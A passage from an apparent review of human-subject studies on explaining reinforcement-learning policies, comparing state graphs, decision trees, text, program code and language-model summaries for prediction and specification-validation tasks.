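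The reported results don't establish the claim, though, because they average the "why" question with the other two. If all ten extra correct answers for patched agents came from the "why" question, the xSRL graph improved accuracy on it by 11 points. If people also did worse on another question, the improvement was larger. For the agent without a patch, any gain on "why" must have come with an equal loss on the other two questions.

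The "why" question also favors the xSRL graph, because an arrow marked "safety decision" nearly states the answer. Such a label is a legitimate benefit if it is right, but answering from it shows that people can read a written reason, which is easier than working one out.

The videos also make the overall accuracy hard to interpret. People had already seen the agent fail without a patch and succeed with one, so they could have answered the question about success without a graph. If everyone had answered it correctly for the agent without a patch, accuracy on the other two questions would have averaged only about 41% with either graph.

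The graphs also don't always match what the agents do. The xSRL graph correctly predicted the agent's action 63% of the time for the original agent, 43% under attack and 32% to 34% with a patch. A person could therefore read a patched agent's graph perfectly and still be wrong about its next action most of the time.

### Choosing the safer agent

A fourth question asked which of two agents was safer, the patched one or the one without a patch. Guessing would give 50%.

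| Explanation | AdvExRL | RRL-MF | SQRL | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values only | 40% | 93% | 77% | 70% |
| Plain graph | 83% | 90% | 80% | 84% |
| xSRL graph | 70% | 90% | 83% | 81% |

The plain graph again did about as well as the xSRL graph. Shefin and colleagues think both graphs helped because they show the agent's whole route, including whether it reaches the goal. If so, people compared outcomes and had little need for the risk values.

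People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Among people who saw only the values for AdvExRL, 40% chose correctly, which is worse than guessing, yet 53% said they were confident. Among those who saw the plain graph for RRL-MF, 90% chose correctly but only 45% were confident.

The researchers themselves got more out of the risk values. They used the xSRL graph to find high-risk states and attacked the agent there, which reduced its safety by about 72% when they attacked half of the time. They then patched the agent and measured the improvement. The graph was useful here, but a program could also pick out the nodes with the highest risk values, so this is little evidence that the diagram helps a reader.

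A display that marks dangerous situations can help people find them. In *Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior*, Gros, Groß and colleagues tested one with 68 students. The display is a street map, not a state diagram, and marks where a simulated car crashed or nearly crashed. Half of the students used the map, and the rest saw only the recorded drives. The map gave no statistically significant advantage when the researchers showed students particular situations and asked, for example, whether an accident was avoidable. When the students had to find such situations themselves, those with the map found about 15% more and explained them correctly more often. Shefin and colleagues chose the risky states for their participants, so they didn't test this kind of search.

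### One graph for each robot

Questions about teamwork are harder, because the answer may depend on several agents at once. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) studies teams in which each robot follows its own policy and sees only its immediate surroundings. The robots rescue victims, fight fires and clear obstacles, and some tasks need more than one robot.

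Their summary, HDS, uses a Hasse diagram, which shows what comes before what and leaves the rest unordered. The algorithm goes through one recorded run robot by robot. It makes a node for each task, labels it with the robots that completed it, and draws an arrow from each task to the next task the same robot completed. It then removes any arrow that a longer path makes unnecessary.

Suppose robot 1 fights a fire and then helps rescue a victim, while robot 2 clears an obstacle and then helps with the same rescue. The diagram has arrows from "fire" and "obstacle" to "victim", and the "victim" node is labeled with both robots. There is no arrow between "fire" and "obstacle", because neither robot did both tasks and the records don't show which came first.

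Instead of this diagram, the people in the study saw a table of which robots do which tasks, along with written rules about the order. The display covered the three most frequent plans in 100 runs, gave the likelihood of each and outlined the most likely one in red. The alternative was a set of policy graphs adapted from CAPS, one per robot, placed side by side with each robot's most likely sequence highlighted.

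Twenty people, recruited through university mailing lists, used both displays and answered six questions with each. There were three types:

- **Assignment:** can a certain robot complete a certain task?
- **Likelihood:** which robots are most likely to complete it?
- **Order:** must one task always come before another?

People answered an average of 4.25 questions correctly with HDS and 3.1 with the graphs. The difference is statistically significant, and response times were similar. The score with the graphs is low. Assignment and order questions have yes-or-no answers, so if each type came up twice, guessing would give two correct answers on average, not counting the likelihood questions.

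Boggess and colleagues attribute the difference to the graphs not showing how robots work together, which people have to work out by comparing them. This explanation is reasonable, but the researchers report only the total score for each display, not the accuracy for each type of question. HDS also replaced the graphs with a table and sentences, and showed three plans instead of every recorded sequence. Any of these changes could have helped.

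HDS's size advantage is also less clear than it looks. For nine robots and seven tasks, an HDS diagram had 8 nodes and the side-by-side graphs had 534. But each HDS diagram covers one run, while the graphs cover all 100. Every run in that setting produced a different diagram, so covering them all would take 100 diagrams with 800 nodes in total. The three most frequent plans would represent only three runs, and a rule that held in all three could fail in the other 97.

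### Why people liked the graphs anyway

After using each display, people rated it on seven qualities, such as how well it helped them understand the team and how trustworthy it was. People rated HDS significantly higher only on completeness. Before asking for ratings, the researchers told people their scores with each display.

Boggess and colleagues suggest that people were used to the flowchart style of the graphs. Someone who has used flowcharts before can follow the arrows, and each robot's graph makes sense on its own. The difficulty is in relating the graphs to each other, because nothing on the page marks what is missing between them. A person might therefore find every graph clear and blame a wrong answer on the question or on their own carelessness. The study had 20 participants, however, so it could also have missed a moderate preference for HDS.

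An earlier experiment by the same researchers had a similar result. In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) showed 116 people a team's most probable course of action, either as a chart of who does which task when or as an animation. On average, people answered 1.8 of 2 questions correctly with the chart and 0.9 with the animation. Yet they rated the chart significantly higher only on completeness, not on understanding.

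Other tests used both teams of robots to compare written answers to questions such as "When does the robot rescue the victim?" In these tests, the answers that led to better performance also got higher ratings on all seven qualities. Ratings may therefore mislead mainly when the less useful format is familiar or attractive, but four comparisons by one research group can't settle this.

Researchers still use ratings as a main measure. *CausalXRL* (2026) assesses how explainable its causal graphs are by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "I feel I can anticipate the agents' next moves". The 2022 experiment shows why it is worth also asking people to predict the moves.

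### Following one path at a time

A small pilot suggests that people prefer a single path to a network of paths. In *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning*, Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues (2024) built diagrams of clustered states from recordings of Atari games. A neural network compressed each screen into a short list of numbers, and an algorithm grouped screens that were similar and close together in time. Each group became a node, shown with a typical picture. A map showed the paths of six agents through these nodes, and a slider laid out the nodes in order from left to right.

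Nine people with a computer science background but no expertise in reinforcement learning took part. They watched an animation of one agent playing and had to pick out the same agent from the six, using either the diagrams or six full animations. They did this for five games and got similar results with both formats. Takagi and colleagues take this as a sign that the diagrams preserve the important information.

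The pilot is too small to show that. The researchers compared the formats separately for each game, with nine answers per format. Even if all nine people had been right with one format, at least five would have had to be wrong with the other for the difference to be statistically significant. The task also doesn't require understanding, because a person can match pictures without knowing what the agent is trying to do. One participant reported ignoring the map and skimming the nodes to compare them with the animation.

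The comments are more informative than the scores. Most people found the slider useful and used it more than the map. Opinions on the map were divided, and some people found it cluttered or hard to follow while watching the animation. The map, the part that resembles a state diagram, is meant to show how several paths relate. This task required only one path at a time, so the map might be more useful for a question that involves several.

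### Which questions a diagram can answer

Suppose two robots search a building, and 100 recorded runs follow three plans:

| Runs | Robot 1 searches | Robot 2 searches |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | south room | north room |
| 30 | north room | south room |
| 30 | north room | east room |

Each robot has its own diagram. Robot 1's diagram has an arrow to the north room marked 0.6 and one to the south room marked 0.4. The robot then gets stuck 10% of the time in the north room and 30% in the south room. Robot 2's diagram has arrows to the north, south and east rooms marked 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

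To answer "Where does robot 1 usually go?", the reader compares two arrows and finds that the answer is "north". Questions about the next action can be answered the same way once the reader has found the right state.

*How often does robot 1 get stuck?* The answer combines both paths: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.18, or 18%. A reader who follows only the most likely path will say 10%. Questions about overall safety often require combining paths like this, and highlighting the most likely path makes the mistake more tempting.

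*Do the robots ever search the same room?* They never do, but a reader would probably say yes, because the most likely path in both diagrams leads to the north room. Someone who knew some probability might multiply 0.6 by 0.4 and expect it to happen in 24% of runs. Careful reading wouldn't correct the mistake, because the separate diagrams don't show which choices occurred in the same run. For the same reason, they don't show that robot 1 always goes south when robot 2 goes north.

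Neither diagram shows why robot 1 goes south, unless someone adds the reason as a label, as Shefin and colleagues did for safety.

A single diagram of the whole team would answer the question about sharing a room, since it would have one arrow for each of the three plans. But such diagrams grow quickly with team size. In Boggess and colleagues' 2022 experiments, the joint graph had 63 states and 577 transitions for three search-and-rescue robots, and 732 states and 5,048 transitions for four. The researchers considered these graphs too complex for people and showed only the most probable path. In the example, that path would be the plan followed in 40 runs, so a reader would not see the plans followed in the other 60.

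## Decision trees compared with text and program code

Decision trees are usually far smaller than diagrams of a whole robot team, because a tree only describes how an agent picks its next action. A researcher can also easily rewrite a tree as sentences or program code that gives the same answers, so an experiment can change the format while keeping the content fixed.

### A copy of the policy or the policy itself

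Some researchers train a network first and then grow a tree that imitates it, which they call distillation. Craven and Shavlik made their trees this way, and Zhang and colleagues do so with a procedure called DAgger. A tree trained only on recordings of an agent will eventually make a wrong move and reach a situation the agent never encountered, where it has no example to follow. DAgger also lets the tree act, adds the situations it reaches to the training data, and retrains it. The tree then imitates the agent more closely, but a person can still read the tree correctly and be wrong about the agent.

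Other researchers use the tree itself as the policy, so there is no separate network that it could misrepresent. Such trees are hard to train because reinforcement learning usually improves a policy by adjusting its numbers slightly in whichever direction raises the reward. Slightly moving the threshold of a yes-or-no test usually changes none of the answers, so the reward stays the same and doesn't indicate which direction is better.

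Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, solve this with trees whose tests give graded answers. The answer at a node is

μ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(β·x − φ))).

Here x is the list of features the agent observes, β contains a weight for each feature, φ is a threshold, and α sets how sharply the answer changes near the threshold. The answer, μ, always lies between 0 and 1. Each ending of the tree holds a probability for every action. If a tree has one node and two endings, its output is μ times the first ending plus (1 − μ) times the second. Because every ending contributes to the output, a small change to any of these numbers changes the output slightly, so the tree can learn in the same way as a network.

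The training method still matters. Silva and colleagues analyzed a toy problem with four positions, in which the correct threshold was 2.5. Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action, could settle at five different thresholds, only one of which was correct. Policy-gradient training, which adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly, could settle only at about 2.465, so they trained their trees with policy gradients.

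A graded tree is hard to read, because each node mixes all the features and no ending gives a single answer. After training, Silva and colleagues make it discrete in three steps:

1. At each node, they keep only the feature with the largest weight.
2. They divide the threshold by that weight and turn the graded answer into a yes or a no.
3. At each ending, they keep only the action that the tree favors most.

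In a made-up example, a node in a pole-balancing tree gives the pole's angle a weight of 2 and its speed a weight of 1, with a threshold of 1 and α equal to 1. If the angle is 0.4 and the speed is 0.6, the weighted sum is 1.4 and the graded answer is 0.6, which leans toward yes. The discrete node only checks whether the angle is above 0.5, so its answer is no.

The conversion can therefore change what the agent does, and the average scores show how much this matters. Higher scores are better, and the last column shows an ordinary decision tree that learned from recordings of the best model for each task:

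| Task | Neural network | Graded tree | Discrete tree | Imitating tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 500 | 500 | 499.5 | 66.3 |
| Lunar Lander | 87.7 | 97.9 | −88.0 | −280.9 |
| Wildfire tracking | −86.7 | −32.0 | −36.4 | −67.9 |
| StarCraft II mini-game | 6.6 | 6.6 | 4.2 | −3.0 |

The discrete tree scored almost as well as the graded tree in pole balancing, but in Lunar Lander it lost far more than the graded tree's entire score and ended up below zero. The discrete tree is an exact description of the agent only if it controls the agent. If engineers ran the graded tree for its performance and showed users the discrete one, the users would again be looking at a copy, and in Lunar Lander it would be a poor copy.

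The discrete trees performed better than the imitating trees on all four tasks. But the imitating trees learned only from recordings, without the extra situations that DAgger collects, so this result doesn't show that distillation is generally worse.

### A tree, a rule list and a network

Silva and colleagues also tested their trees on 15 people in an online questionnaire. Each person worked with a discrete tree, a rule list and a neural network for pole balancing. A rule list is a tree in which every "yes" leads straight to an action. For each model, people worked out what the agent would do in five situations, then rated how understandable and usable the model was.

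The researchers first reduced the network's weights to two possible values so that people could do the arithmetic. Even with this simpler network, people rated the tree and the list much higher and finished much faster with them. When they saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up if they had been given it instead.

Silva and colleagues report ratings and times, but not how many answers were right. Their results show that people prefer following a few tests to multiplying and adding, and are faster at it. This is good evidence against working through a network by hand, but few people would try that anyway. It would be more useful to compare trees with other readable formats, or with no explanation.

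### Working beside an agent whose tree is on the screen

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, tested decision trees on people who were busy with another task. A person and a simulated robot had to build an 89-piece house in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build with blocks. The robot could collect and craft materials, but only the person could build.

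Two small decision trees controlled the robot, each with two levels of tests and four leaves. One predicted what the person was doing, and the other used this prediction to choose the robot's next job. The researchers designed both by hand and changed the second as work on the house progressed. The trees on the screen therefore matched the robot's policy exactly, and the study tested how well people could read and use them, but not whether such trees could be extracted from a neural network.

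The researchers compared three displays. One gave no explanation. Another gave a short phrase stating the trees' current conclusions, such as what the robot was doing. The third showed the trees with the current path highlighted. All three also showed the game from the robot's point of view.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display and stopped every two minutes to answer questions. The supplement to Paleja and colleagues' paper lists the questions, which were of three types:

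- **What is happening now**, such as what the robot is doing. The explanations made no significant difference, presumably because people could see the answer in the game.
- **How the robot decides**, such as whether it could craft an axe under its current strategy, or whether it takes the wood in the chest into account. The phrase helped people answer these questions, and the trees helped more.
- **What will happen**, such as the robot's next action, or what the person would have to do to make it chop wood. People did better with the trees than with no explanation.

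The trees therefore improved people's understanding of the robot, at least while they were only watching.

In the second experiment, 30 people built the house with the robot three times, once with each display. They believed they were working with three different robots, but the program was always the same. Everyone had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. Before working with the robot, each person built the house alone. Their times fell into two clusters, so the researchers called the 17 faster people experts and the 13 slower ones novices.

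Novices finished significantly faster with the phrase than with no explanation. They got no such benefit from the trees, and were slower with the trees than with the phrase. Experts were slower with explanations than without them, and slower when the display covered both the robot's action and its guess about the expert than when it covered only the action.

People could probably read the trees, since the tutorial included questions to check this. Paleja and colleagues think they failed because the explanations distracted them from building. The researchers had also designed the robot to be cooperative, so experts may have been able to predict what it would do and had little to learn from its trees. Both ideas fit the results. But the researchers divided people into experts and novices only after seeing their times, and both groups were small, so the pattern needs to be tested again with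 new people.

The difference between the two experiments matters more than the exact pattern. A supervisor watching a robot has time to read its tree, which may help them understand the robot, but a person working alongside it may do better with a phrase that takes a second to read, or with no explanation at all.

Both groups tended to rate the robot with trees as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot without an explanation, even though the trees didn't help either group build faster.

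### One policy in four formats

The most direct comparison of formats comes from Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*. They recruited 231 people online and asked them to predict the behavior of a simulated car on a three-lane highway. Each person saw the car's policy in one of four formats:

- a decision tree
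- basic text, which a template generated from the tree
- simplified text, with easier wording and indentation
- a program, written as a series of if-else statements

The policy was a complete tree with three levels of tests, so it had eight leaves. The researchers chose it from 200 driving policies that people had specified, none of which was larger. All four formats described this policy completely and correctly. The experiment therefore shows how well people read each format, but not how well they would understand a tree extracted from a network, which might be larger, less accurate or stranger.

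Everyone first watched a one-minute video of the car. For each of four eight-second clips, they then chose what the car would do next from five options, such as "move right and speed up", and rated their confidence in the answer. After receiving the explanation, they answered the same four questions again. Finally, they rated statements about the agent, such as "This explainable agent would be easy to use".

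The researchers counted correct answers and also calculated a score that takes confidence into account. A correct answer adds the person's confidence, which ranges from 0.2 to 1, to a total, and a wrong answer subtracts it. The score is the total after the explanation minus the total before it. For example, someone who first gets two of the four questions right, with a confidence of 0.4 on all four, has a total of 0. If they get three right after the explanation, with a confidence of 0.8 on all four, their new total is 3 × 0.8 − 0.8 = 1.6, and their score is 1.6 − 0 = 1.6.

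After the explanation, people with the tree answered about 1.3 more questions correctly than people with the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than people with the basic text, adjusting for how many they got right beforehand. With only four questions, this is a large difference. Confidence scores were also higher than with the simplified text, by about 2.5 points for the tree and 1.4 for the program. Tambwekar and Gombolay report no significant difference between the tree and the program.

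One likely reason is that a tree makes it easy to skip conditions that don't apply. A reader who knows the traffic around the car can answer three questions, follow one path and ignore the other seven. In a paragraph, the reader has to find the relevant conditions among the rest. The experiment didn't test this explanation, though, and the indentation in the simplified text should also have helped readers skip irrelevant conditions.

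People given the simplified text nevertheless rated the agent as significantly more useful than people given the tree did. Tambwekar and Gombolay describe this as a tradeoff between preference and performance, but the mismatch is narrower than that phrase suggests. The tree did no worse than either kind of text on ease of use, where only the program scored significantly lower, and the format had no significant effect on trust.

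"Preference" is also a loose word for this result, because each person saw only one format and couldn't compare it with the others. The usefulness questions were about future use, such as whether using the agent "will improve my performance". A person might reasonably find an agent with a tree less appealing to work with, even if the tree helped them predict the car.

### Who reads trees well

People with less computer science experience did relatively better with the simplified text, but the tree must also have helped some people with no such experience to answer correctly, assuming that experienced people were spread evenly across the formats. Only 46 of the 231 people reported any experience, so they would have made up about a fifth of each group. Even if the tree had given each of them four more correct answers than the text, the average would have risen by only 0.8, and the actual difference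 was more than 1.1.

More experienced people also rated text less favorably relative to the program. Some people without programming experience found the program confusing, and one said that it made them "second guess" their first choice. The researchers measured experience with a single self-rating, so they can't tell which skill made the difference. Whether people considered themselves visual or verbal learners had no significant effect on their predictions or ratings.

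The introductory video showed the car either reaching a finish line or crashing, although the policy was the same in both versions. People who saw the crash had a worse attitude toward the agent but predicted its actions about as well as the others.

*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) reports mixed results for trees in a smaller study. Its 30 participants used explanations given as language, trees and feature-importance maps, which show which inputs mattered most. They ranked language higher than the maps and were faster with it than with trees, but they made significantly more mistakes in a row with language than with trees. The paper still describes language as the "gold standard" for the task because it did better on most of the study's measures.

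Mistakes in a row are especially important if an explanation is supposed to reveal faults. A single mistake may be a slip, but a reader who makes several in a row has probably misunderstood something without noticing. To avoid such misunderstandings, a safety engineer might accept an explanation that takes longer to read.

People overrated the text in Tambwekar and Gombolay's study, but they can also overrate familiar diagrams, as they did with the policy graphs in the study of robot teams by Boggess and colleagues. Designers therefore have to test what people can do with each format, because always choosing the less popular one won't correct for the bias.

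These experiments also did not test large trees. The Minecraft trees had four endings and the highway tree had eight, and the experiments on longer rule lists suggest that people would read larger trees more slowly. Researchers have also used trees to present temporal logic rules for validation, and people might do worse with trees on that task.

### Letting a language model read the tree

If laypeople struggle with trees, a language model can explain the tree to them. In the method of Zhang and colleagues, the model explains one decision at a time. It receives the decision's path through the tree, a description of the task, and some examples of good explanations.

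Even in a deep decision tree, a single path is short enough to fit in a prompt. Including the path also makes the language model less likely to describe what a sensible agent would do instead of what this agent did. In one test, an agent ignored victims and rubble and followed a fixed route. GPT-4 recognized this strategy in 80% of cases when it had the path, in 5% when it had examples of the agent's behavior, and never when it had neither. Recognizing such strategies matters for finding faults, because faulty agents often don't do the sensible thing.

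However, a path through the tree covers only the current decision. When an agent in the search-and-rescue task was about to reach its goal, GPT-4 used the path to predict the agent's next action correctly only 40% of the time for one strategy, compared with 75% when it had examples of past behavior. The tests that led to the current action contained little information about the next one. A person with the whole tree could work through it again for the new situation.

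Zhang and colleagues tested the explanations on 29 people, drawn from a university. People watched an animation of the agent moving through the building and predicted its next action. They then received an explanation and predicted again. There were four kinds of explanation:

- a language model's explanation based on the path
- a language model's explanation based on examples of the agent's behavior
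- the path itself, converted into text by a fixed template
- a human expert's explanation

People predicted most reliably with the path-based explanations and the expert's, which did not differ significantly. According to the paper's appendix, the odds of a correct prediction with a path-based explanation were about 14 times as high as with no explanation, 18 times as high as with an example-based explanation and 4 times as high as with the templated path. The main text matches the same three figures to different comparisons, but all three differences are significant in both places.

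The templated path is the most informative comparison because it contains the same tests that the language model received. If people were right 50% of the time with the template, odds four times as high would mean that they were right 80% of the time with the model's explanation, so rewriting the path helped a lot. The model could write, for example, that the agent was exploring before clearing rubble, while a reader of the template had to work this out from a list of tests. But the template was text, and Tambwekar and Gombolay's results suggest that a diagram of the path might have done better. The study doesn't show whether a language model's explanation would beat a tree drawn on the screen.

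People's preferences again differed from their performance. In side-by-side comparisons, they clearly preferred the path-based explanations to the template. But they liked the example-based explanations about as much as the path-based ones, even though they predicted far worse with the example-based ones. In interviews, some people acknowledged that an example-based explanation didn't match the agent's strategy but still rated it equal or better because it could have been true of some other agent. People also preferred the human expert's explanations to the path-based ones, though they predicted about equally well with both.

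People had to mark any false or illogical statements in the explanations. Zhang and colleagues found no significant relationship between the explanations people marked and those that contained invented information, and they conclude that people can't reliably detect it. Their data are too sparse to establish this. The estimated odds ratio was 1.6, but its margin of error implies a plausible range from about 0.25 to 10, which is consistent both with people being misled by invented statements and with people being quite good at spotting them. Their advice to prevent such statements in the first place is sensible either way.

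### Summaries with no tree behind them

Admoni and colleagues leave out the tree altogether. Their system, SySLLM, describes an agent's overall behavior from recordings. It works in three steps:

1. A program converts what the agent sees and does at each moment into sentences, such as "The agent is facing a locked door with a key to the left."
2. A language model reads these sentences, along with the agent's rewards, and writes several candidate summaries. If the recordings are too long, it summarizes them in parts and then summarizes the results.
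3. The system represents the meaning of each candidate as a list of numbers and calculates the average. It chooses a candidate at a middling distance from that average, so that the summary is neither too general nor too unusual.

Graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning checked the system's summaries by watching about two minutes of video of each agent and writing their own. The system's summaries covered 84% of the students' points on average. The students accepted 84% of the points in the system's summaries, with half credit for partial matches. They all rejected a claim that one agent frequently checked for walls in its path and on neighboring tiles. The students compared the summaries with what they saw the agents do, so their agreement doesn't show that the summaries gave the right reasons for that behavior.

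The user study included 192 people and three agents that had to find a key and unlock a door in a small grid world. One agent had a wide view and headed efficiently for its goal, one could see only the nearest tiles, and one acted at random. People compared the text summaries with highlight videos, made up of important and varied moments that an algorithm had chosen from the recordings. The 75.5% preference for text comes from asking people, after they watched a longer video of an agent, which summary better reflected its behavior. They also rated the text higher on all eight qualities in the questionnaire, including clarity and usefulness.

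The researchers then tested whether people could recognize the agents. Each person received either text summaries or highlight videos, and matched each one to one of three short videos of different agents. People did better than guessing with both formats, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats for any of the three agents. For the agent with the narrow view, however, people who received text were significantly more confident in their answers.

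This task may have been too coarse to reveal a difference. The agents succeeded in 93%, 77% and 0% of their runs, so a person could sometimes identify one from a general impression. People could also match a description to an agent without knowing what the agent would do in a new situation. The study shows that most people would rather read about an agent than watch highlights, but not that they learn more by reading. It also doesn't compare the summaries with trees or state machines.

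### What a summary adds and what it leaves out

A good summary can describe patterns that unfold over many steps, which a tree can't easily show. The system wrote that the agent with the narrow view keeps going until it meets an obstacle and then turns, following the wall on its right. A tree would contain the tests behind each turn, but the reader would have to trace them repeatedly to discover that the agent is following a wall. Readers of the summary also don't need to know what the agent's features are or how to read a branching diagram.

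The summary also said that the agent's decisions depended heavily on its immediate surroundings. This was true, since the researchers had restricted its view to a three-by-three square. But the language model had no access to the agent's network, so it could only infer such reasons from the recordings. One participant, who had noticed an agent turning at seemingly random corners, remarked that "The summary explains why," but had no way to check whether the reason it gave was right.

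The Atari machines described earlier show how such inferences can go wrong. Someone summarizing the Ms. Pac-Man recordings would probably write that the agent avoids ghosts, because it appears to. Danesh and colleagues disproved this explanation by removing branches from the machine and running it again, which nobody can do with a paragraph of text.

A summary can also be accurate in general and still mislead about a particular requirement. A summary of the small robot from the first section, which drives in state A, brakes in B and turns in C, might say, "The robot drives when the way is clear and stops when something blocks it." This is easy to understand and correct for a single "blocked" reading, but it would lead a reader to think that the robot stays put until the path is clear, when it actually turns after a second "blocked" reading. A longer summary could mention the turn, but the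 reader still couldn't tell whether it had left out anything else, whereas the table shows all six transitions.

*Explaining Tree Model Decisions in Natural Language for Network Intrusion Detection* (2023) proposes a way to measure what gets lost when a language model puts a tree's decision into words. For a given decision, a program finds the range of values for each input that would lead down the same path of the tree, and uses these ranges to generate questions about what would happen if an input changed. The explanation's score is the share of these questions that people answer correctly after reading it. The correct answers come from the tree, so nobody has to write a reference explanation for comparison.

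For the robot's turn, such a question might be whether the robot would still turn on "blocked" in state A. A reader could look up the answer in the tree but not in the one-sentence summary. The quiz would therefore favor an explanation that listed every condition, and it wouldn't reward one for identifying a strategy such as following a wall. A fair comparison between a tree and its summary would need questions about both detail and strategy. It could also include a group given both explanations, who could check the summary against the tree.

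## Checking and debugging behaviour from an exact description

Validation is harder than forward prediction because the reader has to consider every run, or sequence of events, that a description permits.

Suppose a delivery robot has to reach a door within ten steps without stepping in a puddle on the way. The program that plans its routes follows this rule:

G[0,5] (not in the puddle) and F[0,10] (at the door)

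The rule is written in signal temporal logic, which adds time windows to temporal logic. G means "always", F means "at some point", and the brackets give the steps each part applies to. So the robot must stay out of the puddle from step 0 to step 5 and be at the door at some point between step 0 and step 10.

A person might test the rule by imagining a sensible route, where the robot walks around the puddle and reaches the door after four steps. That run obeys the rule and meets the requirement, as do many others. But the robot can also obey the rule and break the requirement by wandering for five steps, crossing the puddle at step 6 and reaching the door at step 8. If the robot can move in four directions or stay put, there are almost ten million sequences of ten moves. Nobody can check them all, so a reader has to work out what kind of run could go wrong, or notice that the two time windows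 differ.

A model checker would easily find the bad run if someone had written the requirement as a formula. People have to check the behaviour themselves when nobody has stated the requirement precisely, such as taking proper care around cyclists. Validation experiments use simple requirements instead, so that the researchers know the right answers.

### Will these rules always win the game?

Siu and colleagues tested 62 people, some from the general public and some from research groups in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Each person judged 30 sets of rules for a blue team playing capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. There were three possible answers:

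- The rules are valid, because every plan that follows them wins.
- The rules are invalid, because no plan can follow them.
- The rules are invalid, because some plans follow them and lose.

The rules appeared as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree. Everyone had practiced with all three formats and earned money for each correct answer.

On average, people got 13.6 of the 30 answers right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. That average is higher than the 33% expected from random guessing among three answers, but lower than the 50% or so that a person would have scored by always answering "valid", since half of the rule sets in the pool were valid.

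The format made no significant difference to validation. Trees gave no significant advantage, although they helped people predict a simulated car's next action in Tambwekar and Gombolay's experiment. Participants tended to prefer the English text but were no more accurate with it. The length and nesting of the rules had no significant effect either, but all the rules were fairly short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

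Accuracy did depend on whether the rules were valid. People were right more often than wrong about valid rules, but they were wrong much more often than right about rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, which would produce the mistake in the puddle example. Approving faulty rules is more dangerous than rejecting valid ones, which wastes time, because the fault goes uncorrected.

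The three answer choices may exaggerate this bias, although the effect was large. Someone who saw that the rules were invalid but picked the wrong reason apparently got no credit, whereas valid rules didn't require choosing a reason.

People who knew formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28), only 13 participants counted as familiar with the field, and their scores varied widely. They were very confident in their answers, even the wrong ones. People without this background were slightly less confident when wrong, but the difference was too small to be useful. An expert's confidence would therefore be little help in deciding which rules to check again. Siu and colleagues add that these experts rarely check rules by hand in their work.

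### Drawing runs before answering

Making people work through examples first might keep them from approving rules too quickly. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* with 55 people and a similar game. A robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming next to an opponent, and people judged whether each of ten sets of rules would always make it win. This time there were only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%.

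A control group only had to answer. The other two groups had to draw three runs on the map that obeyed the rules and won before answering "valid", or one that obeyed the rules and lost before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, software checked whether each run obeyed the rules.

| Group | Accuracy | Standard deviation | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 13 points | 20 minutes |
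| Drawing without feedback | 66% | 16 points | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 16 points | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than guessing, but the differences between them were not significant. Drawing runs took about twice as long for little or no gain. But the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Each group had roughly 15 members after Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who had given up. The results are compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of about 16 points. Four of the eight came from the control group, so excluding them may have made that group look better.

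The drawings are more informative than the scores. Without feedback, 34% of the runs people drew broke the rules, so many people had misunderstood the rules or made careless mistakes. But when the rules were invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn runs that obeyed the rules than people who answered correctly. Those who answered wrongly had understood the rules well enough to draw winning runs, and then concluded that the robot would always win. Asking for three winning runs may have encouraged this mistake, because it had people look for successes.

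One participant described a better approach, which was to look for ways the robot could fail. The participant imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If it couldn't get caught, the participant checked whether it could still miss the deadline. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such failures, or having software show them.

Unlike in the earlier experiment, people were not significantly less accurate on invalid rules, so the bias toward "valid" is plausible but not yet well established for this kind of task.

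### What people misread in a formula

Some readers probably misunderstand the rule before they start searching for a bad run. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied such misunderstandings in linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of steps without time windows. Their participants were students in a university logic course and 29 researchers who had already used this temporal logic. Most of the rules concerned a panel with red, green and blue lights.

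| Rule | Common misreading | Actual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| If red is on, red is on three steps later | This applies whenever red is on | This applies only to the first step |
| Red until green | Green may never come on | Green has to come on eventually |
| Red until green | Red has to go off when green comes on | Red may stay on |
| If red is on, blue is on | Blue comes on one step later | Blue is on in the same step |

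Students made errors in 23% to 24% of their answers when they translated formulas into English, and researchers made errors in 15%. Translating English into formulas was harder, with error rates of 47% for students and 28% for researchers. Half of the 57 students in one round, and 9 of 11 in another, thought "red until green" doesn't guarantee green.

These misreadings can lead a validator to approve a bad rule or reject a sound one. Take the rule "if the path is blocked, the robot brakes". Without "always" in front, it covers only the first step, so a robot that starts on a clear path could later drive into a wall without violating the rule. A validator who mentally adds "always" will approve it. A validator who thinks "until" guarantees nothing will reject a sound rule that uses it, because they see failures that the rule actually excludes. So misreadings alone don't explain a general bias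 toward answering "valid".

Problems with the notation can't account for all the errors in the capture-the-flag experiments. Hurley and colleagues left "until" out of their rules, and Siu and colleagues found no improvement when they replaced the symbols with English words. Many of the other errors probably occurred because people had trouble finding the bad run.

People may find it harder to recognize that a run violates a formula than that it satisfies one, even when someone else supplies the run. Greenman and colleagues had also asked people whether particular runs satisfied particular formulas. Siu and colleagues reanalyzed these answers and found that people were right significantly more often than wrong in every case except one group's answers about runs that violated the formula.

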